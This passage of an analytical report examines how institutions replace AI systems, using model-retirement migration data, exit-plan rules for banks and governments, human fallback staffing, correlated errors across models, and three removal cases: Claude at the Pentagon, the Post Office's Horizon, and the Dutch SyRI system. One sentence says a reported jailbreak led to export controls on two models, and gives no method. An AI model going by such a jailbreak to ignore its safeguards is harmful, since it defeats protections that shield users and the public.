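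An estimated 82 per cent of the genuine moves came after the shutdown date. Half of the changes Kim timed came more than 39 days after shutdown. Among the late moves in the checked sample, 40 per cent were repairs to a working product, but 45 per cent were planned changes that mentioned no fault. Some of those projects may no longer have been using the model, so Kim goes too far in saying that the late projects had already started to fail.

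Customers with more notice tended to move earlier. On Kim's estimates, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by a little over 60 per cent. Individual retirements vary a lot, as these unadjusted figures show:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Shutdown | Moves after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | August 26, 2026 | 14% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | May 7, 2026 | 71% |
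| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | December 6, 2024 | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | March 26, 2026 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | February 19, 2026 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | June 15, 2026 | 79% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | April 20, 2026 | 86% |

Much of the evidence for long notice comes from the Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. Customers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. It had also closed only about a month before Kim collected the data, and usually only 27 per cent of late moves happen within a month of a closure. If late moves from this service follow the usual pattern, the late share of its moves would eventually rise from 14 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. That would still be the lowest share in the table, so a year's notice probably does help, though less than one would conclude from the 14 per cent.

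When a model disappeared, requests to it usually returned an error and the feature stopped. In about 8 per cent of genuine moves, the program had hidden the error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In a benefits office, a similar fault might treat a missing answer as a lack of evidence and refuse every claimant. Software should therefore stop and alert someone when the model fails to answer. Replacing the old model's name with a new one didn't always restore the service, because some replacements rejected settings that the old model had accepted.

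Few projects were ready to switch models. Only 3 per cent of the changes were in code that already sent its requests through an abstraction layer, which is software that lets a program change models without rewriting each request. Another 4 per cent added one during the switch. A fifth of the messages describing the changes mentioned such a layer or a fallback, but far fewer changes built one. Only 4.5 per cent of the messages mentioned a set of tests.

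Projects that already had an abstraction layer moved late 70 per cent of the time, about as often as the rest. Experience didn't reduce lateness either. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 per cent of moves were late both the first time and afterwards. The typical fix added 20 lines of code with a layer and 8 without, perhaps because larger programs are more likely to have a layer. Kim nonetheless concludes that having one makes the fix smaller.

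These are open-source projects, and an agency with a contract and an account manager might do better. Still, popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the suppliers' retirement lists and raises an error before the shutdown date. An office could also make one employee responsible for tracking the dates, since emailed warnings may go to a contractor who has left.

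A retirement date forces customers to replace a model, but it does little to reduce their dependence on its supplier. Among changes that named a new model, only 8 per cent switched to another supplier, and 16 per cent added a second supplier alongside the first. Most of the rest moved to another model from the company that had retired the old one.

### Exit plans that regulators require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A bank must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business or harming its service to customers. It must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer its data, and sufficiently test the exit plan. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps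 the service running.

DORA also requires banks to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace before they sign a contract, though they may still sign after weighing the costs and benefits. Supervisors also have some direct oversight of suppliers, which covers 19 critical ones, according to Tuominen, a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board. A bank that uses a commercial AI model for loan decisions would probably need an exit plan for it, but DORA doesn't cover benefits offices.

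Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has similar expectations. Its *SS2/21* distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, for example after a supplier goes bankrupt. It expects firms to start planning before they sign the contract, when they can still compare suppliers, and to estimate how many people an exit would need and how long it would take. They should also define a successful exit in measurable terms. The PRA lets firms choose the method and accepts temporary measures, such as a right to keep using the technology after the contract ends.

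The PRA expects firms to test plans for a stressed exit only "as far as possible", since a firm can't make a supplier go bankrupt as a test. But it can rehearse the parts it controls, such as restoring its data in another system. In a 2019 review of insurers, the PRA found useful practices such as naming the people who would carry out the plan and securing a right to take on the supplier's employees. That right could help an organization that relies on AI and has lost its own specialists, although a supplier's engineers may not know how to decide a benefit claim.

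Australia's standard applies directly to AI in government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* tells agencies to plan which parts of a system to shut down or reuse, analyse the effects on their work, and tell the people affected about the schedule and any alternatives, but it doesn't tell them to rehearse the plan. Although the statement uses "must", IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency only "encouraged" others to begin applying the standard.

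### Do institutions test their plans?

The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that at the end of 2023, before DORA took effect, 82 per cent of the critical functions European banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95 per cent were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so about 78 per cent of outsourced critical functions appeared hard to move either way. The data come from the banks' own registers, so they reflect what banks believed about leaving a supplier, not what happened when one tried.

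In March 2026, Tuominen said some banks were still behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity, and promised on-site checks. According to KPMG, this year's inspections cover both exit strategies and resilience testing. Suppliers' own dependencies get less attention. *Financial firms risk disruption by neglecting supplier exit plans* (Knowles, 2025) reports that almost 80 per cent of financial firms surveyed hadn't checked whether their technology suppliers could cope if a key supplier of their own failed. Escode, which helped run the survey, sells exit-planning services and so has an interest in the result.

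Banks rehearse the recovery plans they would use in a financial crisis. Forvis Mazars' *The EBA publishes Report on banks’ dry run testing* describes a European Banking Authority review of these rehearsals, which found that they work best as part of ordinary risk management rather than as an exercise to satisfy a supervisor. That is probably true of rehearsing the replacement of an AI system too, but a bank can be well prepared for a financial crisis without knowing how to leave its cloud supplier.

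There is clearer evidence that regulators require tested exit plans than that such plans work, so an office can only find out whether its own plan works by trying it.

### Falling back on people

Deciding 10,000 claims a month by hand, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 38 full-time caseworkers. An office that kept all 38 in reserve would save little by using AI. It can keep far fewer if it decides in advance which work must continue and which can wait.

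Denmark's central bank has proposed this kind of reduced service for banking. In the same magazine as Tuominen, the central bank's assistant governor, Peter Storgaard, describes an emergency system that would let people use their cards, receive salaries and transfer money even if a bank's main systems were down for a long time. A secure vault would hold a copy of essential deposit data. The system is meant to protect the services society needs most, without keeping every part of each bank running.

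The benefits office could copy the idea by storing a daily list of who is owed what in a place the AI system can't change. If the system stops running, the office pays existing claimants the same amount as last month and corrects any errors later. Caseworkers decide only urgent new claims, such as those from people with no money for food. If 15 per cent of claims are urgent, caseworkers would have 1,500 to decide each month. That is 750 hours of work, which six full-time caseworkers could just manage.

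Six is too few in practice, because some will be ill or on holiday and all of them may be slow at first. The office might train ten, most of whom normally do other jobs. They could practise by reviewing the random samples that the office already needs for measuring errors. With 400 sampled claims a quarter, each of the ten would decide about three a week. Nobody has measured whether that is enough to maintain a caseworker's skills, so the office should compare the group's speed and accuracy from one rehearsal to the next.

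The other 8,500 claims a month would have to wait, and a three-month outage would leave 25,500 people without a decision. A new AI system might clear the backlog quickly, but some of those people would already have fallen behind on their rent. Before an emergency, the office should agree on the longest acceptable wait and publish it. Otherwise, supporters of the incumbent system could point to any queue as a reason to switch it back on.

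The published rules give little guidance on how often to rehearse. DORA requires periodic reviews of exit plans, and some large banks must let outside specialists simulate a cyberattack on their live systems at least once every three years. Three years is too long for an AI system, since its model may change every year. A reasonable schedule would have one team work without the system for a day each quarter, and the whole office for two days a year.

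On those days, an administrator should disable the system's access. If staff only pretend the system is off, they won't discover that the fraud team's weekly report depends on it. The first rehearsal should be in a quiet week, with someone ready to restore access if payments are at risk.

### Is standby wasteful?

A manager could fairly object that the office is paying for a replacement it may never use. Suppose the office spends 1 million a year on readiness, which slows the growth of its switching cost from 5 million to 1 million a year. As in the earlier example, the switching cost starts at 6 million and the rival is worth 20 million over five years.

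| Year of the move | Switching cost without readiness (millions) | Switching cost with readiness (millions) | Spent on readiness so far (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| 13 | 71 | 19 | 13 |

Replacement stays worthwhile through year 13 instead of only through year 2. However, an office that waits until year 13 will have spent 13 million on readiness for a switch that gains it 1 million. Counting that spending, the plan makes a profit only if the office switches by year 6. The manager's objection is therefore right for a system that the office is unlikely to replace for a decade.

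Few AI systems last that long without a forced change, since suppliers keep retiring models. Readiness also protects an office that stays with its supplier. Suppose the best rival is only as good as the incumbent. In year 6, an unprepared office would have to spend 36 million to switch, so the supplier could overcharge it by up to 7.2 million a year for five years before switching would save money. For a prepared office, the limit is 2.4 million a year. The supplier may never exploit the difference, particularly if it charges every customer the same price, but the possible saving of 4.8 million a year is nearly five times the yearly cost of readiness.

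The amount of 1 million and its effect are invented, and no study has measured what such spending achieves in a public office. Tursio's faster second migration suggests that preparation can save a lot of work. Some of the benefit is temporary, because the supplier of the standby model may retire that model too, and the office then has to test another. An office can limit the cost by preparing carefully for systems that pay pensions and hardly at all for one that drafts newsletters. The PRA similarly expects stronger backup arrangements from a major bank that moves its core systems to the cloud than from a small one.

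### Replacements that fail in the same way

A replacement may also make the same mistakes as the system it replaces, because companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the errors of any two were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But shared training can't explain all of this correlation, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

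*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the point more generally, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent ones. Suppose two unrelated systems each get 4 per cent of the benefits office's claims wrong. If their errors fall at random, both will be wrong on about 16 of 10,000 claims. But if each gets 1 per cent of the simple half wrong and 7 per cent of the complicated half, they will share about 25 errors, because both make more mistakes on complicated claims.

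Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether some pairs of models share fewer failures than others. To measure how different each pair was, they ran 38 models' answers to open-ended questions through a file-compression program, because texts with many patterns in common compress better together. They then counted how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086.

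So choosing a less similar model might halve the shared failures but wouldn't eliminate them. The exact levels are uncertain because the correction for chance accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for questions that are hard for every model. The comparison between similar and different pairs of models is more convincing because the relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary training often fails to produce diverse models unless developers aim for them.

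To measure shared errors during parallel running, reviewers should check a sample of the claims on which the systems agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Suppose each system wrongly refuses 400 claims, and 200 of those are the same. Switching systems would not help those 200 claimants, and their cases would not appear among the disagreements. In a sample of 400 claims on which the systems agree, reviewers would find about eight of these errors.

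How much it matters that a replacement shares the current model's weaknesses depends on why the office wants to switch. If the supplier has doubled its price, a replacement with the same weaknesses is still cheaper. If the current model misjudges disabled claimants, a similar model may do the same, so the office should test every candidate on the claims that the current model got wrong. Caseworkers also make mistakes, but theirs are likely to be different, which is another reason to keep some caseworkers in practice at deciding claims.

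Two very different models can still fail together if they run on the same cloud service. DORA requires banks to consider this risk when they have several contracts with one supplier or with closely connected suppliers. The benefits office should host its standby model with a different company from the one that hosts its current model, and store the daily list of payments outside both companies.

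## Cases of removal: Claude at the Pentagon and the Post Office's Horizon

The imaginary benefits office could choose when to replace its system and spend years preparing. In February 2026, the US defence department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified systems, and the removal took a little over seven. In 2015, Britain's Post Office hired a company to replace its Horizon accounting system, but its branches were still using Horizon ten years later.

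### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The US military began using Claude for classified work in 2024, largely through other companies' products. According to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, officials could access it through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform made by Palantir, a data company. Claude sorted and analysed information inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets.

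Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving each strike. It argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance could violate civil rights. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes". It said it did not intend to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). But it held that the law and the armed forces, not a private company, should decide how to use a military tool.

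Anthropic feared that a customer would use its model for something harmful that the law did not clearly forbid, while the Pentagon feared that a supplier's restrictions would stop an operation halfway through.

Before talks broke down, the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. It also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. The government was treating Claude as too useful to lose even though it was treating Anthropic as too dangerous to keep as a supplier. An institution can easily end up holding both views when it depends on a supplier it no longer trusts.

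### From the order to the last system

On February 27, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million.

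Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on classified networks. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Signing a contract did not give the Pentagon a working replacement for Claude. On March 17, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In early June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times'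 *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

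The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, explains that the Pentagon had planned to finish the removal by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems. The removal therefore took about 220 days and finished about five weeks late.

吳 (2026), in the Taiwanese account *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, reports that several sources told the BBC the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. The sources described the kind of intelligence work that Maven does, which seems to conflict with Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months before. Both could be true if the late use was in other systems, or if engineers had connected new models to Maven while some users kept the old one. Michael also did not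 say what his 90 per cent measured. The remaining tenth could be a very different amount of work depending on whether he was counting systems, users or daily requests.

Taken at face value, his figure implies a steady pace. If the first 90 per cent took 195 days, the last 10 per cent would take another 22 at the same rate and finish on October 2, which is almost exactly when it did finish. Long migrations often slow down near the end, when only the difficult systems are left. Either this one did not slow down, or the 90 per cent was a generous estimate because officials had not measured progress precisely.

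### What slowed the Pentagon down

Michael said he had already warned Hegseth that the department relied on one software provider and had no alternative, and called it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Fortune (2026)). Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only model the department had authorised for classified settings. Even a better model from a rival could not have replaced it until that model passed the same security checks.

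Palantir then had to rebuild parts of its own product, Maven. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained many prompts and workflows its developers had made with Anthropic's tools (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful.

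Still, the Pentagon could keep Maven while Palantir changed the model inside it. Soldiers did not have to learn a new platform, and the department did not have to move its intelligence data to a new owner. Removing Palantir as well would surely have taken longer. The case is therefore evidence about replacing one component, but it provides little evidence about how easily the Pentagon could leave Palantir, which supplies the system around that component.

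Users also resisted. In a March story by Reuters, carried by the radio station WDEZ, people working with the military said that some users were delaying the switch and that others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. One IT contractor complained that career staff had only just made operators comfortable with AI. The order allowed six months, so the users who delayed were not breaking it, and they had some reason to expect a settlement. A California court suspended one of the two designations on March 26. Government officials were still giving inconsistent messages in September, when the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

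When a removal might be reversed, everyone who likes the incumbent system has a reason to wait, so an office should settle any appeal quickly.

The February order included a phase-out so that the military could keep using Claude for a time, as it did in Iran. Some coverage nevertheless treated that use as a breach. Ticong (2026), for example, writes in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that a ban should not "show up on the battlefield". Cutting Claude off on the first day, during a war and with no approved successor, would have shown that the Pentagon could not do without the system, even though it was able to remove it.

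No account of the phase-out describes Claude doing anything to stay in service. The delay came from technical dependence, security approval and people who preferred the old model.

### Was the replacement any better?

The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal because of a disagreement over terms, not because Claude worked badly. It gave the order before testing the alternatives on classified work. The best public evidence on quality is a handful of remarks.

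In March, the IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. The models had changed over those six months, so the contractor and Michael may both have been right at the time, but each also had a side in the dispute. A small blind comparison would have been better evidence than either remark, and a department of that size could easily have paid for one.

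Another official told Vincent that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let them build agents or connect the AI to their inbox, so Claude would have been slow there too.

Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute" with Anthropic, because the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. He now wants several models because, he says, the leader changes every month or even every week. Having several would make the next removal easier only if each model can do the others' work. If one handles satellite images and another drafts reports, the Pentagon will depend on two suppliers instead of one.

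### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, which went much further than cancelling a contract. The company never claimed a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon had blacklisted it under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled on August 27 that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still drop Claude, but according to Popular AI's summary, the government could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company.

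The federal appeals court in Washington handled the second designation and consistently leaned towards the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). MeriTalk reports that for the following months Anthropic was shut out of defence contracts but could still work with other agencies.

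On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Federal Times, it took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and saw no sign that Congress had meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

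Claude is unlikely to return to the Pentagon however the full court rules, since even the ruling that Anthropic won lets the Pentagon buy from someone else. This suggests that removal rules can give a buyer a nearly unlimited right to stop using a system without letting it punish the supplier everywhere else. That limit also makes removal easier to defend, because a supplier that faces only the loss of one contract has less reason to contest it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the contract was worth.

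### When the supplier's side ends access

The Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier would switch off its model. To prevent this, a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, Constantin reports.

That same month, Anthropic's customers did lose two models overnight, but because of the US government. It placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access on Friday, June 12. According to Masnick (2026), the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, which the government had heard about from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Developers in India were among those who lost access.

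The models were new, and Fable 5 had been public for only about a week, so few customers can have built much on it. The same order a year later could have stopped work in thousands of offices. Their contracts would have helped very little, because Anthropic was following a legal order, and an exit plan with a six-month transition works only if the old supplier can keep providing the service.

The June memo doesn't help these customers either, because it protects American troops from suppliers. The Indian developers needed protection from the supplier's government. Their work could have continued only if they had a fallback that didn't depend on the supplier, such as an open-weight model on their own computers or people who could still do the job.

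### Horizon's faults and the evidence about them

Horizon shows how long an institution can keep a system that harms people. It is ordinary accounting software with no AI, so it isn't evidence of how models behave. In 1996 ICL, a computer company owned by Fujitsu, won the contract to build a system that would run post office counters and let people collect benefits with a card. The benefits department pulled out in 1999 after long delays. The Post Office kept the rest and began installing it in its branches that year.

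Horizon sometimes reported that money was missing when it was not. The sub-postmasters who run most branches had to make up shortfalls themselves. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that used Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told a public inquiry in January 2024 that everyone involved had known about bugs since the system was introduced.

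The Post Office used Horizon's records as evidence against the sub-postmasters who complained about the system. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. Sub-postmasters rarely could, because Fujitsu held the detailed logs and its engineers testified for the prosecution. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

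In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired, found part of the problem when it reported two defects that had affected 76 branches. The firm also said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide faults, and the Post Office emphasized that statement. Two years later the Post Office ended the firm's work, an example of how an evaluator can depend on its client.

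The decisive evidence came out in a lawsuit brought by 555 sub-postmasters. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been "remotely robust". He thought the version in use by 2019 was much better. So the Post Office was no longer using the version that had done the worst damage, although in a 2024 survey for the inquiry, more than half the sub-postmasters still reported unexplained discrepancies since 2020.

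The Post Office's interest in keeping Horizon went beyond convenience. Every fault it admitted threatened old convictions and exposed it to compensation claims, so managers who might have wanted a better system also had a reason not to look closely at the existing one. An agency that has refused thousands of benefit claims on an AI system's advice would have the same reason not to examine that system.

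The Post Office could have limited the harm from Horizon long before it found a replacement. By 2015 it had stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters on the system's figures, while branches still used Horizon every day to sell stamps and pay out cash. Stopping these prosecutions required no new software, and the Post Office could have done it in 2000.

### Why the Post Office couldn't replace it

IBM was the first company the Post Office hired to build a successor to Horizon, in 2015. The Post Office cancelled the project the following year and stayed with Fujitsu. It later tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, which would have kept the same software but given Fujitsu less control over it. That attempt failed in 2022 because the old software was too hard to move. Extensions to Fujitsu's contract then cost more than £95 million.

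Meanwhile the Post Office was building its own replacement for Horizon, which it wanted in its branches by 2025. A government review concluded in 2024 that the project could not succeed as planned. The project's estimated cost had risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and its completion date had slipped by as much as five years. The Post Office dropped the project soon afterwards and began looking for software it could buy.

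Those estimates change how much better a new system must be to justify switching. If it would last ten years, it would have to be worth £18 million a year more than Horizon under the first estimate, and £110 million a year more under the second. The rising cost came partly from the project itself, so it doesn't only reflect how entrenched Horizon had become. But after 25 years of Horizon, a successor had to handle everything a branch does, from banking to parcels, in thousands of branches run by people the Post Office doesn't employ.

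Fujitsu's contract was due to end in March 2025, but the Post Office extended it for another year. Under plans from that period, branches would depend on Horizon until about 2030, 15 years after the contract with IBM. By then, some branches would have used it for three decades.

The two cases differ partly in how determined the leaders were to replace the system. The Post Office had the legal power to replace Horizon at any time, but for most of those years its leaders were defending it. The Pentagon's leaders wanted Claude gone and said so in public every few weeks. But they could also buy a substitute, while the Post Office had to have most of its own built, and more determination would not have made IBM's software work.

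### SyRI, which nobody had to replace

The Dutch government stopped using its System Risk Indication (SyRI) much faster. SyRI combined personal data that different public bodies held about work, taxes, benefits and housing, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. When the court in The Hague ruled against it on February 5, 2020, the government ended its use and decided not to appeal.

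The government would not reveal how SyRI assessed risk, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The judges counted this secrecy against the system, whereas in many disputes it protects an incumbent because critics can't prove that it makes mistakes. They held that a law which interferes with private life has to let people check what is done with their data, and this one didn't. The campaigners did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

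A rule like that could help with AI models, whose workings are hard to inspect even when the supplier cooperates. But taken literally, it would rule out nearly every advanced model. A workable version would require the institution to prove that its decisions are accurate, using samples that outsiders can check, and to stop using the system if it can't.

SyRI was easy to remove because nobody's pension depended on it. It produced lists of people to investigate, and inspectors could still find fraud in other ways. Demand for such systems continued after its removal. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", that allows public bodies and companies to pool data to fight fraud and crime.

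### Comparing the three

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Horizon | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dispute over permitted uses | Cost and age at first, later the scandal | Lawsuit by campaigners |
| Removal authority | President and defence secretary | Post Office, with government funding | Court in The Hague |
| Evidence | Users' opinions, few public test results | Supplier's logs, until sub-postmasters sued | Government kept the risk model secret |
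| Ownership | Amazon and Palantir provided access to the model | Fujitsu ran the software and data centres | Public bodies held the data |
| Replacement | Commercial rivals, after testing and approval | IBM and in-house projects, both abandoned | None needed |
| Planned time | Six months | About four years for the in-house project | None |
| Actual time | A little over seven months | Unfinished ten years after the first attempt | Two years in court, then almost at once |

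The time each removal took is more closely related to the availability of a replacement than to the quality of the evidence. The Pentagon had hardly any published evidence that Claude should be removed, yet it finished the removal within weeks of its deadline. By the end of 2019 the Post Office had a court judgment hundreds of pages long about Horizon's faults, but it made no progress in removing the system. SyRI needed no replacement. Good evidence can persuade an authority to remove a system, but the authority may still have to find replacement software.

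The systems' ages would also explain this pattern. Claude had been in classified use for about two years when the order came, while Horizon had been in branches for about sixteen years when IBM arrived. If links and habits build up over time, the older system should be harder to remove, whatever its rivals are like. The three cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate the effects of age, the supply of replacements, and the determination of the people in charge.

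The three cases are also a poor sample, because all of them became famous through a lawsuit or a scandal. An agency that replaces a model over a weekend doesn't make the news, and neither does one that has given up trying. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often removal succeeds or how long it normally takes.

Only the Pentagon case involves a modern AI model, and conditions there unusually favoured the buyer. The Pentagon is one of the world's largest customers and could order its contractors to cooperate. At least three capable rivals wanted the work, and one signed within hours. The court in Washington was also reluctant to interfere during a war. Even so, the Pentagon took more than a month to begin the removal and missed its deadline. A county benefits office would have a smaller budget, fewer engineers and much less influence over its supplier, but it would also have fewer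 systems to change and no classified networks.

There is also little evidence beyond the Pentagon's own word that it has stopped using Claude. As Goodwin and Salem pointed out, nobody can reliably identify the code that Claude Code wrote, so some of it may still be running in military software. That matters if officials believed their claim in court that the supplier itself was a threat.
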